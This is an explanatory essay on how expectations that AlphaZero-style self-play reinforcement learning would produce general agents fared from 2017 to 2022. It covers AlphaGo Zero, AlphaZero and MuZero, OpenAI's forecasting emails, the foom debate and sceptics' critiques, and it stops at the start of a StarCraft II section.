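# How the expectation that AlphaZero-style learning would produce general agents fared, 2017 to 2022

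## What did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero do, and what did they depend on?

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, presented it in the journal *Nature* in October 2017. Earlier versions had learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, starting with random moves. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

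AlphaZero was trained with a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect more of a numerical reward. Some researchers expected the same method to produce general agents within a few years, in robotics and in open-ended environments. A general agent is one system that performs well across many different tasks, including tasks it never trained on. By the end of 2022, most of the progress towards general agents was coming from networks that learn to predict text, and people still disagree about whether RL had stalled. The disagreement matters today because laboratories now apply RL to those text-predicting networks, and some people expect that to lead quickly to transformative AI.

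### The basic terms, in a game with five counters

In a simple game, two players start with five counters and take turns removing one or two. Whoever takes the last counter wins. A program that plays this game is an agent because it observes a situation and acts in it over many steps. Its environment is whatever it acts in, here the counters, the rules and the other player. Its reward is +1 for winning and −1 for losing, with no reward before the game ends.

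A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes, such as "with four counters left, take one nine times in ten". A value estimate is a forecast of the final reward from a given position. With three counters left, the player to move is in a lost position because the opponent can always take whatever remains, so a good value estimate is close to −1. With four counters left, the right move is to take one, which leaves the opponent in the lost position, so the value is close to +1.

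In self-play, an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. Arthur Samuel of IBM used this method for checkers in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, used it for backgammon in the 1990s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). A player can work out every position in a game with five counters, but nobody can do this in Go, so a Go program has to estimate. When a neural network chooses the actions or estimates their value, the method is called deep reinforcement learning (deep RL).

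### How AlphaGo Zero trained

Before 2017, self-taught Go programs had reached only a weak amateur level. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the new step as putting a lookahead search inside the training loop and training the network to imitate the search.

The loop starts with one neural network whose adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, are random, so its outputs are useless at first. The network takes in the current position $s$ and the seven before it. It outputs a list of move probabilities $p$, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing, and a value $v$ between −1 and +1 for the player about to move.

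Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead that follows promising lines of play and neglects the others. It runs 1,600 simulated lines, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each line starts from the current position and at every step picks the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value the search has found for the move so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much weight untried moves get. The search favors moves that have turned out well, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates that position once, and the result goes into the averages for all the moves that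 led there. Other Go programs used to play fast random games to the end from such positions, but Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that the new program did not use them.

After 1,600 lines, the share of visits each move has received gives a second list of probabilities, $\pi$. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move at random according to $\pi$, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move may be tried. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and is scored by the rules. Each position then gets a result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move there won the game and −1 if that player lost.

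Then the network learns. The program stores every position with its $\pi$ and its $z$, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ is the squared error between the predicted and the actual winner. The term $-\pi^{\top}\log p$ is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, and it is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The last term penalises large parameters, with $c$ set at 0.0001, to keep the network from fitting chance patterns in the recent games.

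The counter game illustrates this, with invented numbers. With four counters left, an untrained network gives both moves a probability of 0.5 and the position a value of 0. The search finds that taking one counter wins and spends 90% of its visits on that move, and the program goes on to win. The value term is then $(1-0)^2 = 1$ and the policy term is $-(0.9\ln 0.5 + 0.1\ln 0.5)$, or about 0.69. If training moves the network to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a value of 0.9, the value term drops to 0.01 and the policy term to about 0.33, the minimum for that search result.

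The loss uses no human moves. The search usually picks better moves than the network's raw probabilities would, so training the network to match the search improves it, and a better network makes the next search stronger. Each new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it could replace that version in generating training games.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in the three-day run. It then played AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, under the same time limits as that match. A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that used the same algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features.

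AlphaGo Zero needed far more hardware to train than to play. It played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee had needed 48. During training, updating the network took 64 graphics processors and 19 servers, and the self-play games required more hardware on top of that. Assuming about 200 moves a game, playing 4.9 million games one at a time at 0.4 seconds a move would take about twelve years. Finishing them in three days would require running about 1,500 games at once.

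For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training, so human examples were unnecessary in Go. DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's trained network without search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 and the network alone rated 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo of 2015. Much of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength therefore came from looking ahead, which requires knowing exactly what each move will do.

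"Without human knowledge" therefore has a limited meaning, and Silver and colleagues state the limits. They gave the program the complete rules, which it used to simulate positions during its search; a procedure for scoring finished games; an input format matched to the grid of the board; and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value.

### AlphaZero: one algorithm, three games

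Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which removed most of what was particular to Go. AlphaZero predicted an expected result instead of a probability of winning, since chess and shogi (Japanese chess) allow draws. It did not use rotations and reflections of the board, because pawns only move forward. It also dropped the 55% test and kept updating a single network. The settings were the same for all three games, except that the exploration noise depended on each game's typical number of legal moves.

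| Game | Self-play games | Training time | 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built on decades of hand-crafted chess and shogi techniques. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in *Science* a year later, Go training took longer, at 13 days, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s AlphaZero AI is the new champion in chess, shogi, and Go* (2018).

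AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, during which DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. The self-play alone took about 20,000 chip-hours, equivalent to more than two years on one chip.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. That description fits the algorithm but not any agent it produced, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves on an 8×8 board and the shogi network among 11,259 on a 9×9 board, so neither could take the other's position as input. The training method carried over from chess to shogi, but learning each new game meant starting again from random play.

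### MuZero: learning the rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules for its search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, has three parts. A representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted immediate reward. A prediction function turns any hidden state into a policy $p$ and a value $v$, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. The tree search runs much as before, but it moves through hidden states instead of simulated board positions.

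To train the model, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds the actions from it into the dynamics function for five steps, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened:

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,l^{r}_k + l^{v}_k + l^{p}_k\,\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The terms $l^v$ and $l^p$ serve the same purpose as the value and policy terms in AlphaGo Zero's loss, and $l^r$ measures the error in the predicted reward. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, so nothing in the loss requires it to resemble a board or a screen. MuZero still depends on the rules in one way, because the environment supplies the legal moves at the actual position, though not deeper in the search.

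MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari 2600 video games, a standard test for RL, with a median score about 20 times that of a human tester. Search helped less on Atari than in Go. Scores improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulated lines per move, and the policy did well with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

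### What the method relied on

Four conditions held in every game that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero mastered. MuZero loosened some of them.

1. A fast simulator that the program can reset at will. AlphaGo Zero used its simulator for two purposes, to look ahead from the current position and to play millions of practice games. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all such results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". MuZero's learned model took over the looking ahead. The practice games stayed. The main Atari agent used 20 billion frames per game, which at the console's 60 frames a second is over ten years of continuous play, and it got through them in 12 hours. A more economical version made do with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was roughly a third as high. No physical robot can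 gather experience at the pace of either. The learned model was also deterministic: it predicted one outcome for each action, and the authors left chance events to later work.

2. An unambiguous result. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer can check it at no cost. Quanta's contrasting case is a self-driving car, whose designers must somehow put prompt arrival, traffic law and the value of human life into one number. MuZero accepts rewards of any size at any point in a game, which is a real extension, but in every test the game itself still kept the score.

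3. Two players with exactly opposed interests and nothing hidden between them. What is good for one side is then equally bad for the other, so one value estimate serves for both, and the search can reason from a position that both can see in full. Silver and colleagues described the AlphaGo Zero approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". MuZero dropped the need for a second player, since most of the Atari tasks involve a single agent and a score. Games with hidden cards, such as poker, remained outside its direct scope.

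4. An opponent of matching strength at every stage. When a beginner plays a copy of itself, about half the games are wins, so the reward carries information from the first day, and the opposition gets harder exactly as fast as the learner improves. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, put it this way to Quanta: find some small trick, and "your opponent immediately uses it against you". MuZero kept this in board games and had nothing to replace it with on Atari, where the difficulty does not adapt to the player. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of ladders, keys and traps, human testers averaged 4,753 points and MuZero scored 0. Random play also scores 0 there, which is probably much of the explanation, because a learner that begins with random moves and never comes across a reward has nothing to learn from. (The difficulty was not absolute, as two earlier RL agents had managed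 2,000 points or more.) The problem of how an agent comes to try actions that lead to a reward it has not yet found has the name exploration, and self-play had largely hidden it.

AlphaGo Zero also began with no prior. A prior is anything an agent already knows or tends to do before it trains on a task by reward. The usual way to supply one is pretraining, which means training a network to predict large amounts of existing data, usually text, before adapting it to particular tasks. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, typically the next word or part of a word from those before it.

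## What was predicted, and by whom?

Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI made the most specific forecasts in June and July 2017, three to four months before DeepMind published its AlphaGo Zero paper. He made them in private emails to Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and helped to fund it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory with 55 employees, and it had come to self-play through its own work on a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI (2024) published the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, its public reply to a lawsuit by Musk.

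### The OpenAI emails, June 2017 to December 2018

The email of 12 June 2017 is a progress report with a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly a person's range of abilities. Sutskever called self-play among several agents "magical". He argued that agents of any ability set one another exactly the right level of challenge, which they can meet only by outsmarting the competition. His example was that children find each other's company challenging, as superintelligences would. Researchers get "something out of nothing", he argued, because the rules of the game can stay simple while the best strategy becomes immensely complex.

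Sutskever set deadlines for some nearer goals. OpenAI would win the one-on-one version of Dota 2 within a month. Within six months, a robot hand would do at least one of three tricks: solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen, or rotate balls in its palm. The hand would learn in simulation and then work in the physical world, a procedure called sim-to-real. Its learning algorithm, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the robot ended up doing, so the robot can learn from failures too. Under "Rapid learning of new games", the item closest to generality, Sutskever reported that OpenAI was not where it wanted to be.

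Sutskever made bolder predictions in the email of 12 July, most of which is about hardware. He claimed that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of their work when an experiment takes longer. Faster computers, he reasoned, would therefore widen the range of possible discoveries. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four to five years, which compounds to a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. He also wrote that the field still lacked ideas for using knowledge of one thing to learn another, building curious systems, finding underlying causes, and coping with situations unlike a system's training. He thought people would find the right algorithms once they had the computers to look for them. In February 2016, however, he had told Musk that AI was out of reach for lack of key ideas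 and that large clusters mattered less.

| Date of email | Author | Forecast | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2017 | Sutskever | OpenAI "will solve" one-on-one Dota 2 | July 2017 |
| 12 June 2017 | Sutskever | A robot hand "will" do at least one of the three tricks | December 2017 |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Robotics "should be completely solved" | July 2020 |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem, win programming contests consistently and produce convincing chatbots | July 2020 |
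| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment, given the right algorithm | 2021 at the earliest |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | The right algorithm, after 2–4 more years of work in a competitive multi-agent simulation | 2023 to 2025 |
| 31 January 2018 | Greg Brockman | AGI "can really happen" within ten years | January 2028 |
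| 17 December 2018 | Sam Altman | Robot-hand demonstrations of all three tricks, with new tasks learned very fast | March 2019 |
| 17 December 2018 | Sam Altman | Short stories and a good dialogue bot, as a "hope" | End of 2019 |

Sutskever's wording varies in strength. He gave AGI by 2025 only a chance, and made it depend on hardware that did not exist yet. He was much more confident about the algorithm, writing that finding it "will actually happen". He hedged the robotics forecast only with "should". He was careful about chatbots, adding that none should pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In the same email, he promised that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier go wrong, by the end of August. That was only about seven weeks away, so he seems to have used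 the word "solve" loosely.

His recipe also lacked AlphaZero's lookahead search. OpenAI's Dota work was model-free RL, in which the policy chooses actions directly and the program never predicts what the environment will do next. AlphaZero and the Dota work both used self-play in a fast simulator, and the forecasts are based on that.

The Dota bot beat the world's best players one-on-one on 11 August 2017, and by January 2018 DeepMind had published both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, answered the same evening that OpenAI had a credible path to AGI in software, namely self-play in a competitive multi-agent environment, "validated by Dota and AlphaGo". He conceded that a "small but finite number of limitations" kept deep learning from working with a human amount of experience.

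"Validated" was too strong a word. One-on-one Dota and Go both have two sides, a clear winner and a simulator that runs as fast as the hardware allows. Neither program had done anything outside its game, and a path to AGI requires that ability. Brockman's ten-year figure is also less firm than it looks in the table, because it comes from a paragraph on fundraising, where he reports that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people of it.

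Sam Altman, also a co-founder, sent Musk a more modest update on 17 December 2018. OpenAI planned a last Dota tournament against a professional team, after which it would "call model-free RL complete". Part of the team would then return to one-on-one Dota with model-based RL, which plans with a learned model, as MuZero would a year later. The email again listed the three robot-hand tricks, now due in the first quarter of 2019, a year or more after Sutskever's first deadline. Altman also reported fast progress on language and on agents that cooperate to build simple structures. The published part of the email gives no date for AGI.

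These claims should be discounted somewhat because the emails were partly about money. The 12 July email includes a request to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5–6 million to run them for a year, and an estimate that the hardware for AGI would cost under $10 billion. Brockman was trying to keep a donor who had just threatened to reduce his involvement to almost nothing. Both men had reason to make the goal look close and the method look proven. OpenAI later published a selection of the emails, with some passages blacked out, to show that it had needed billions and that Musk had known this. Other emails came out through the court case, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets.

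There are still reasons to take these predictions seriously. Musk was getting regular progress reports, so he would soon have noticed if OpenAI missed a short deadline. Sutskever also made the same case for self-play in public in 2018, to audiences he was not asking for graphics processors. He probably believed in the direction he described, but the dates are the least reliable part of the predictions.

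### Sutskever's argument for self-play

The public version is in transcripts of two talks by Sutskever. *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* is a talk he gave to a class on AGI at MIT, and *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018) is a shorter version he gave at a machine-learning conference.

He pointed out that environments outside games do not provide rewards, contrary to the usual description of RL, so somebody has to decide what the agent should learn. Self-play offers a way around this because the other agents provide the task, and evenly matched opponents keep it at the right difficulty. At ScaledML he called this "a perfect curriculum".

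Labelled examples are expensive, but self-play generates its own data, so it lets a laboratory "turn compute into data". Sutskever expected chips for neural networks to become so fast that there would be surplus computing power, and that the laboratories able to use it would gain most. His evidence was the Dota bot, which had gone from random play to beating the world champion in about five months.

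Sutskever then offered what he called "a speculative digression". The human brain has grown quickly over the past two million years. His theory was that our ancestors had reached a point where standing in the tribe mattered more for survival than lions and tigers did, and a slightly larger brain helped in competing with large-brained rivals. He mentioned a paper in *Science* reporting that social apes and social birds had evolved similar behaviour separately, with very different brains. He argued that a simulated society of agents should also develop language, negotiation, trade, politics and a justice system. He said that if such a society is a plausible place for general intelligence to emerge, and if the Dota experience carries over, then the agents' competence should rise very fast.

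Finally, the skills would have to work outside the simulation. Sutskever's evidence for this was an experiment in which two simulated humanoids, starting with no knowledge of how to stand, learn to push each other out of a ring. The researchers then remove one and apply large random forces to the other, which keeps its balance even though it never trained on that task. This is transfer, meaning better performance on one task because of training on another, but the two tasks are very similar, since wrestling had mostly taught the humanoid to stay upright while being shoved.

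At MIT, Sutskever said the "biggest open question" was how to take agents from self-play and have them solve useful tasks that people specify. At ScaledML he said that nobody had yet taken an agent out of self-play and tuned it for a task that was otherwise out of reach. When a member of the MIT audience asked whether the simulation would have to match the physical world, he replied that "if that were the case, we'd be in trouble". He compared the simulation to school, where people learn to solve problems, negotiate and persist but still have a lot to learn when they start work. Agents, he argued, would likewise have to continue training after they left the simulation.

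The argument jumps from "better" to "more general". In the June email, Sutskever had written that agents in self-play must become more intelligent "without bound". AlphaZero's chess network trained through self-play, and it became extremely good at chess and at nothing else. Competition improves whatever abilities help win the game, so for it to produce general intelligence, someone has to build a game that only general intelligence can win. Sutskever said at ScaledML that there is no limit "if you set it up just right", but that setup is the difficult part, and neither talk explains how to do it.

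Sutskever, who made the most aggressive forecasts for self-play, also spent a couple of minutes of his 2018 MIT talk on an alternative, larger language models. During questions, someone described the state of language generation as "pretty abysmal". Sutskever agreed that it was far from great, but said that larger and deeper versions of existing models would go "surprisingly far" with no particular innovation. He imagined a model with a thousand layers and thought that the computing power for it would arrive soon. He did not present this as the route to general agents. He thought fundamental things were still missing, and his main concern was that researchers train a model and then freeze it.

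### DeepMind's claim

DeepMind made a more limited claim when it announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. Silver and Hassabis wrote that it was "still early days" and named three "other structured problems" where similar techniques might help: protein folding, energy consumption and the search for new materials. The sentence naming these problems begins with "if", gives no date and doesn't mention robots or general agents.

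These problems resemble Go more than housework does. Quanta Magazine explained in 2018 that protein folding is hard in the same way as chess. Chemists know the rules well enough to calculate particular cases, but there are too many configurations to try them all. Since 2008, players of the online game Foldit have earned points for the stability of the structures they fold, and a program could similarly compete against its own best score.

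The scientific paper's conclusions made a larger claim than DeepMind's own announcement. They said that pure RL, meaning RL from a random start without human examples, is "fully feasible, even in the most challenging of domains". Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to that sentence in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He reprinted the conclusions in full and complained that they didn't mention the limits of the result. He was right about the conclusions, though Silver and his colleagues did describe their approach elsewhere as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information.

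### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

AlphaGo Zero also revived an older argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about "foom", the idea that one AI system might improve so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely, while Hanson expected AI to come from many companies across the economy that supply specialised parts and accumulated knowledge.

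Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind discarded the Go knowledge that players had built up over centuries, and the program got stronger. A single laboratory did this without a market of suppliers, using one neural network in place of the earlier two. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that nobody bothered to compete. Yudkowsky's case for foom, a rapid jump in AI capability, had rested mostly on AI that improves itself, but Go programs made such a jump without self-improvement.

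Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Computers sort lists better than anyone, and linear regression predicts better than people do in many fields. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Most real problems, he argued, still need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is most of the work. He thought progress had been slow when averaged over everything people do, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. In his view, the best evidence on whether broad intelligence can be simple would come from broad systems, and the human brain was the only one available in 2017.

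The two men argued about how simple general AI would be and how suddenly it would arrive. Neither gave a date for capable robots, and Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". It would therefore be a mistake to group him with Sutskever as someone who expected self-play to produce general agents by a particular time.

Yudkowsky seems right that human expertise was dispensable in Go, and that more of it would have been a poor defence against a fast newcomer. It is harder to extend the argument from Go to everything else. He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, while the wider world is full of facts that take a long time to learn however fast the learner thinks. He called this a "new world-wrecking assumption" and wanted people to write it down and watch for evidence against it. Robots are an obvious place to test it. A program can work out everything about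 Go from the rules, but it can't learn how much friction there is on a particular bottle cap by playing against itself.

### What the sceptics argued

Marcus's objection was that AlphaGo Zero had not started from nothing. He wrote the abilities of any agent as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. A blank slate would have $r$ and $k$ at zero and $a$ close to zero. DeepMind's programmers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board, the tree search and convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. Since $a$, $r$ and $k$ were all well above zero, Marcus took the result to show how much the right built-in equipment helps.

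Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's Atari program of 2015, which was nearer to a blank slate because it had no rules or tree search, only the screen, the score and the joystick moves. He suspected, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go, failed and not reported it. His main inference, which does not depend on that suspicion, was that if the Atari program could not have mastered Go, part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from what people had built into it.

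Marcus took the success at Go, chess and shogi as evidence that the same machinery would work for other two-player, zero-sum, deterministic games in which both players see everything, but would work less well the more a task differed from them. *Diplomacy* requires coalitions, *Civilization* requires trade-offs under uncertainty, and charades requires acting. Even in Go, the program might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of a different size or to lose on purpose. Marcus proposed building more into such systems from the start, including representations of objects, places and causes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had told him at a public debate in October 2017 that nothing on his list needed to be innate. Marcus admitted that his proposal was weaker than his criticism, because nobody had searched systematically for the built-in knowledge that helps across many tasks.

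He had also guessed that a system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either program had. Two years later, MuZero played both. Its tree search was built in, but it learned the dynamics, so his guess was about half right.

Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, criticized learning from scratch as a goal in *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, published in The Gradient in 2018. He asked the reader to imagine learning a board game from a friend who explains which moves are legal but not what they mean or how anyone scores. After losing thousands of games, the reader might win one. Kurenkov argued that no person would learn that way, and he saw no reason to make a machine do so when people can give it demonstrations, instructions or experience from other games.

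Kurenkov called Go perhaps "the hardest easy problem", since only the number of possible moves makes it difficult. Dota 2 lacks most of the properties that make Go easy, and he gave OpenAI credit for it, but the game still runs quickly on a computer and requires no real perception or handling of objects. OpenAI's system had used 256 graphics processors, 128,000 processor cores and thousands of years of play. He added that simple random search, which alters a network's parameters at random and keeps the changes that score better, did about as well as pure RL on several standard tests, so RL might not even be the best way to learn from scratch.

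Some of his claims were loose. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero took a day and "thousands of lifetimes' worth of games" to reach an Elo rating of zero, which almost any human player can manage. At the pace of the three-day run, it would have played about 1.6 million games in a day. Someone who plays three games a day for fifty years plays about 55,000, so the right figure is closer to thirty lifetimes, which is still an enormous amount of practice for a beginner's rating. Sceptics were also misjudging the pace of RL in games. A companion piece, *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, describes Dota 2 as "far beyond our grasp right now", while the longer essay already reports that OpenAI's bots had beaten a human team at a five-a-side version.

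Marcus and Kurenkov agreed that an agent needs a prior but disagreed about where it should come from. Marcus wanted designers to build in structure, as evolution has done for animals. Kurenkov thought an agent could get its prior from data and instruction, without anyone restricting what it might learn later. He had in mind meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly, and zero-shot learning, where a system attempts a task for which it has seen no examples. His view was compatible with text supplying most of the prior, though he did not predict that it would.

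On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial-intelligence laboratory, published forecasts covering the 32 years to 2050. In *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), he observed that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to come into use after a successful demonstration. He recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) that he had been reacting to "an immense amount of hype" about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, including the belief that all manual labour was about to disappear.

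This argument is about adoption and would hold even if self-play worked as well as Sutskever hoped. A laboratory might show a dexterous robot hand on video in 2020 and still be a decade away from one that a factory would buy. In a more recent set of ten-year predictions, Brooks still expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

### How widely researchers shared the expectation

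There is no count of how many researchers had doubts, but most of those Quanta Magazine interviewed for its 2018 article, from several universities and companies, were cautious. Pedro Domingos, of the University of Washington, was not sure that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise easily, because games are so unusual. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, distinguished between having a perfect model of an environment and having to estimate one. François Chollet, of Google, warned against reading too much into games, which people are not very good at anyway.

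Noam Brown said that most strategic situations in the real world involve hidden information, and that most of the field had neglected it. His comment is somewhat more credible because he had built a successful self-play system, the poker program Libratus, which finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals in January 2017. Robohub's *No more playing games* made the related point that self-driving cars offer much less opportunity for anything like self-play.

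Optimists also had some evidence. In February 2018 DeepMind released IMPALA, a single RL system for 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels, and practice on one game seemed to help it with others. In the same article, Sutskever suggested that dialogue programs might train by talking to themselves.

A magazine picks its interviewees, and researchers may sound more careful on the record than they feel. Even so, the forecasts with dates come from a few people at OpenAI, and it would be wrong to say that the field expected general agents from self-play by the early 2020s. Those few people could act on their forecasts, however. In the email in which he called self-play a credible path, Brockman proposed building custom AI hardware and a massive data center within three years, and growing OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

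## Where did the approach go on succeeding?

OpenAI gave self-play its largest test in Dota 2, the game on which Sutskever and Brockman had based much of their optimism. Its 2017 bot had played one-on-one, but in April 2019 a successor called OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in the full five-a-side game. By the end of 2022, RL systems had also reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, controlled the plasma in an experimental fusion machine and found faster ways to multiply matrices. These results support the argument that there was no stall.

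### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one character, a hero, and collects gold to make it stronger. Players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that their program makes about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with 150 moves in Go. At each decision it has between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from.

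The policy is a neural network with about 159 million parameters and a memory of earlier moments in the game. Five copies of it play the five heroes. Each copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could find out, instead of the screen image, because drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. The newest policy plays itself in 80% of training games and an older version in the rest. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network had predicted and less likely if it led to less. It also limits how much each update can change the policy.

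A reward for winning gives little information about which of 20,000 decisions were good, so the team assigned points to a list of events, a practice called reward shaping. Winning earns 5 points, a hero's death loses 1, each unit of gold earns 0.006 and destroying an enemy barracks earns 6. Heroes earn far more late in a game, so the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the time in minutes. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes is worth about 1.3 points. The program also subtracts the other team's average reward, so the two teams' rewards always add up to zero.

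The remaining question is how to divide the points among teammates. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

where $\tau$ has the name "team spirit". Suppose one hero collects 100 gold early on, worth 0.6 points, while its teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.12. With $\tau = 0.3$ the hero gets about 0.46 and each teammate about 0.04. With $\tau = 1$ all five get 0.12. OpenAI started at 0.3, which gave each hero a clear signal about its own fighting, and raised it to 1 over the course of training.

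OpenAI also tried a small run that rewarded only the final result. That agent still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but it needed much more experience than agents trained with shaped rewards. Nobody tested whether an agent trained without shaping would have reached the champions' level.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought equipment, chose which abilities to improve and ran the courier that delivers items. The system used no data from human games except some statistics on which items people buy.

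Training ran for ten months from June 2018. In August 2018 the program lost both its games at The International, the game's world championship. From October it won all twelve of its listed games against professional teams, ending with a 2–0 win over the champions, OG, on 13 April 2019. By then, updates to the network alone had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or roughly $7 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. These updates made up about 30% of the cost.

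OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days to see whether inventive players could exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Players abandoned 3,140 of those, but excluding them only lowers its win rate to about 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

Berner and colleagues suggest that the same methods could solve any continuous game between two opposed teams, if hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. The Dota result makes that fairly believable, but very few useful jobs fit that description.

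### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies on a map they can only partly see, each playing one of three races with different units. Players have about $10^{26}$ possible choices at every step. DeepMind's program AlphaStar played the full game, but it depended heavily on human examples.

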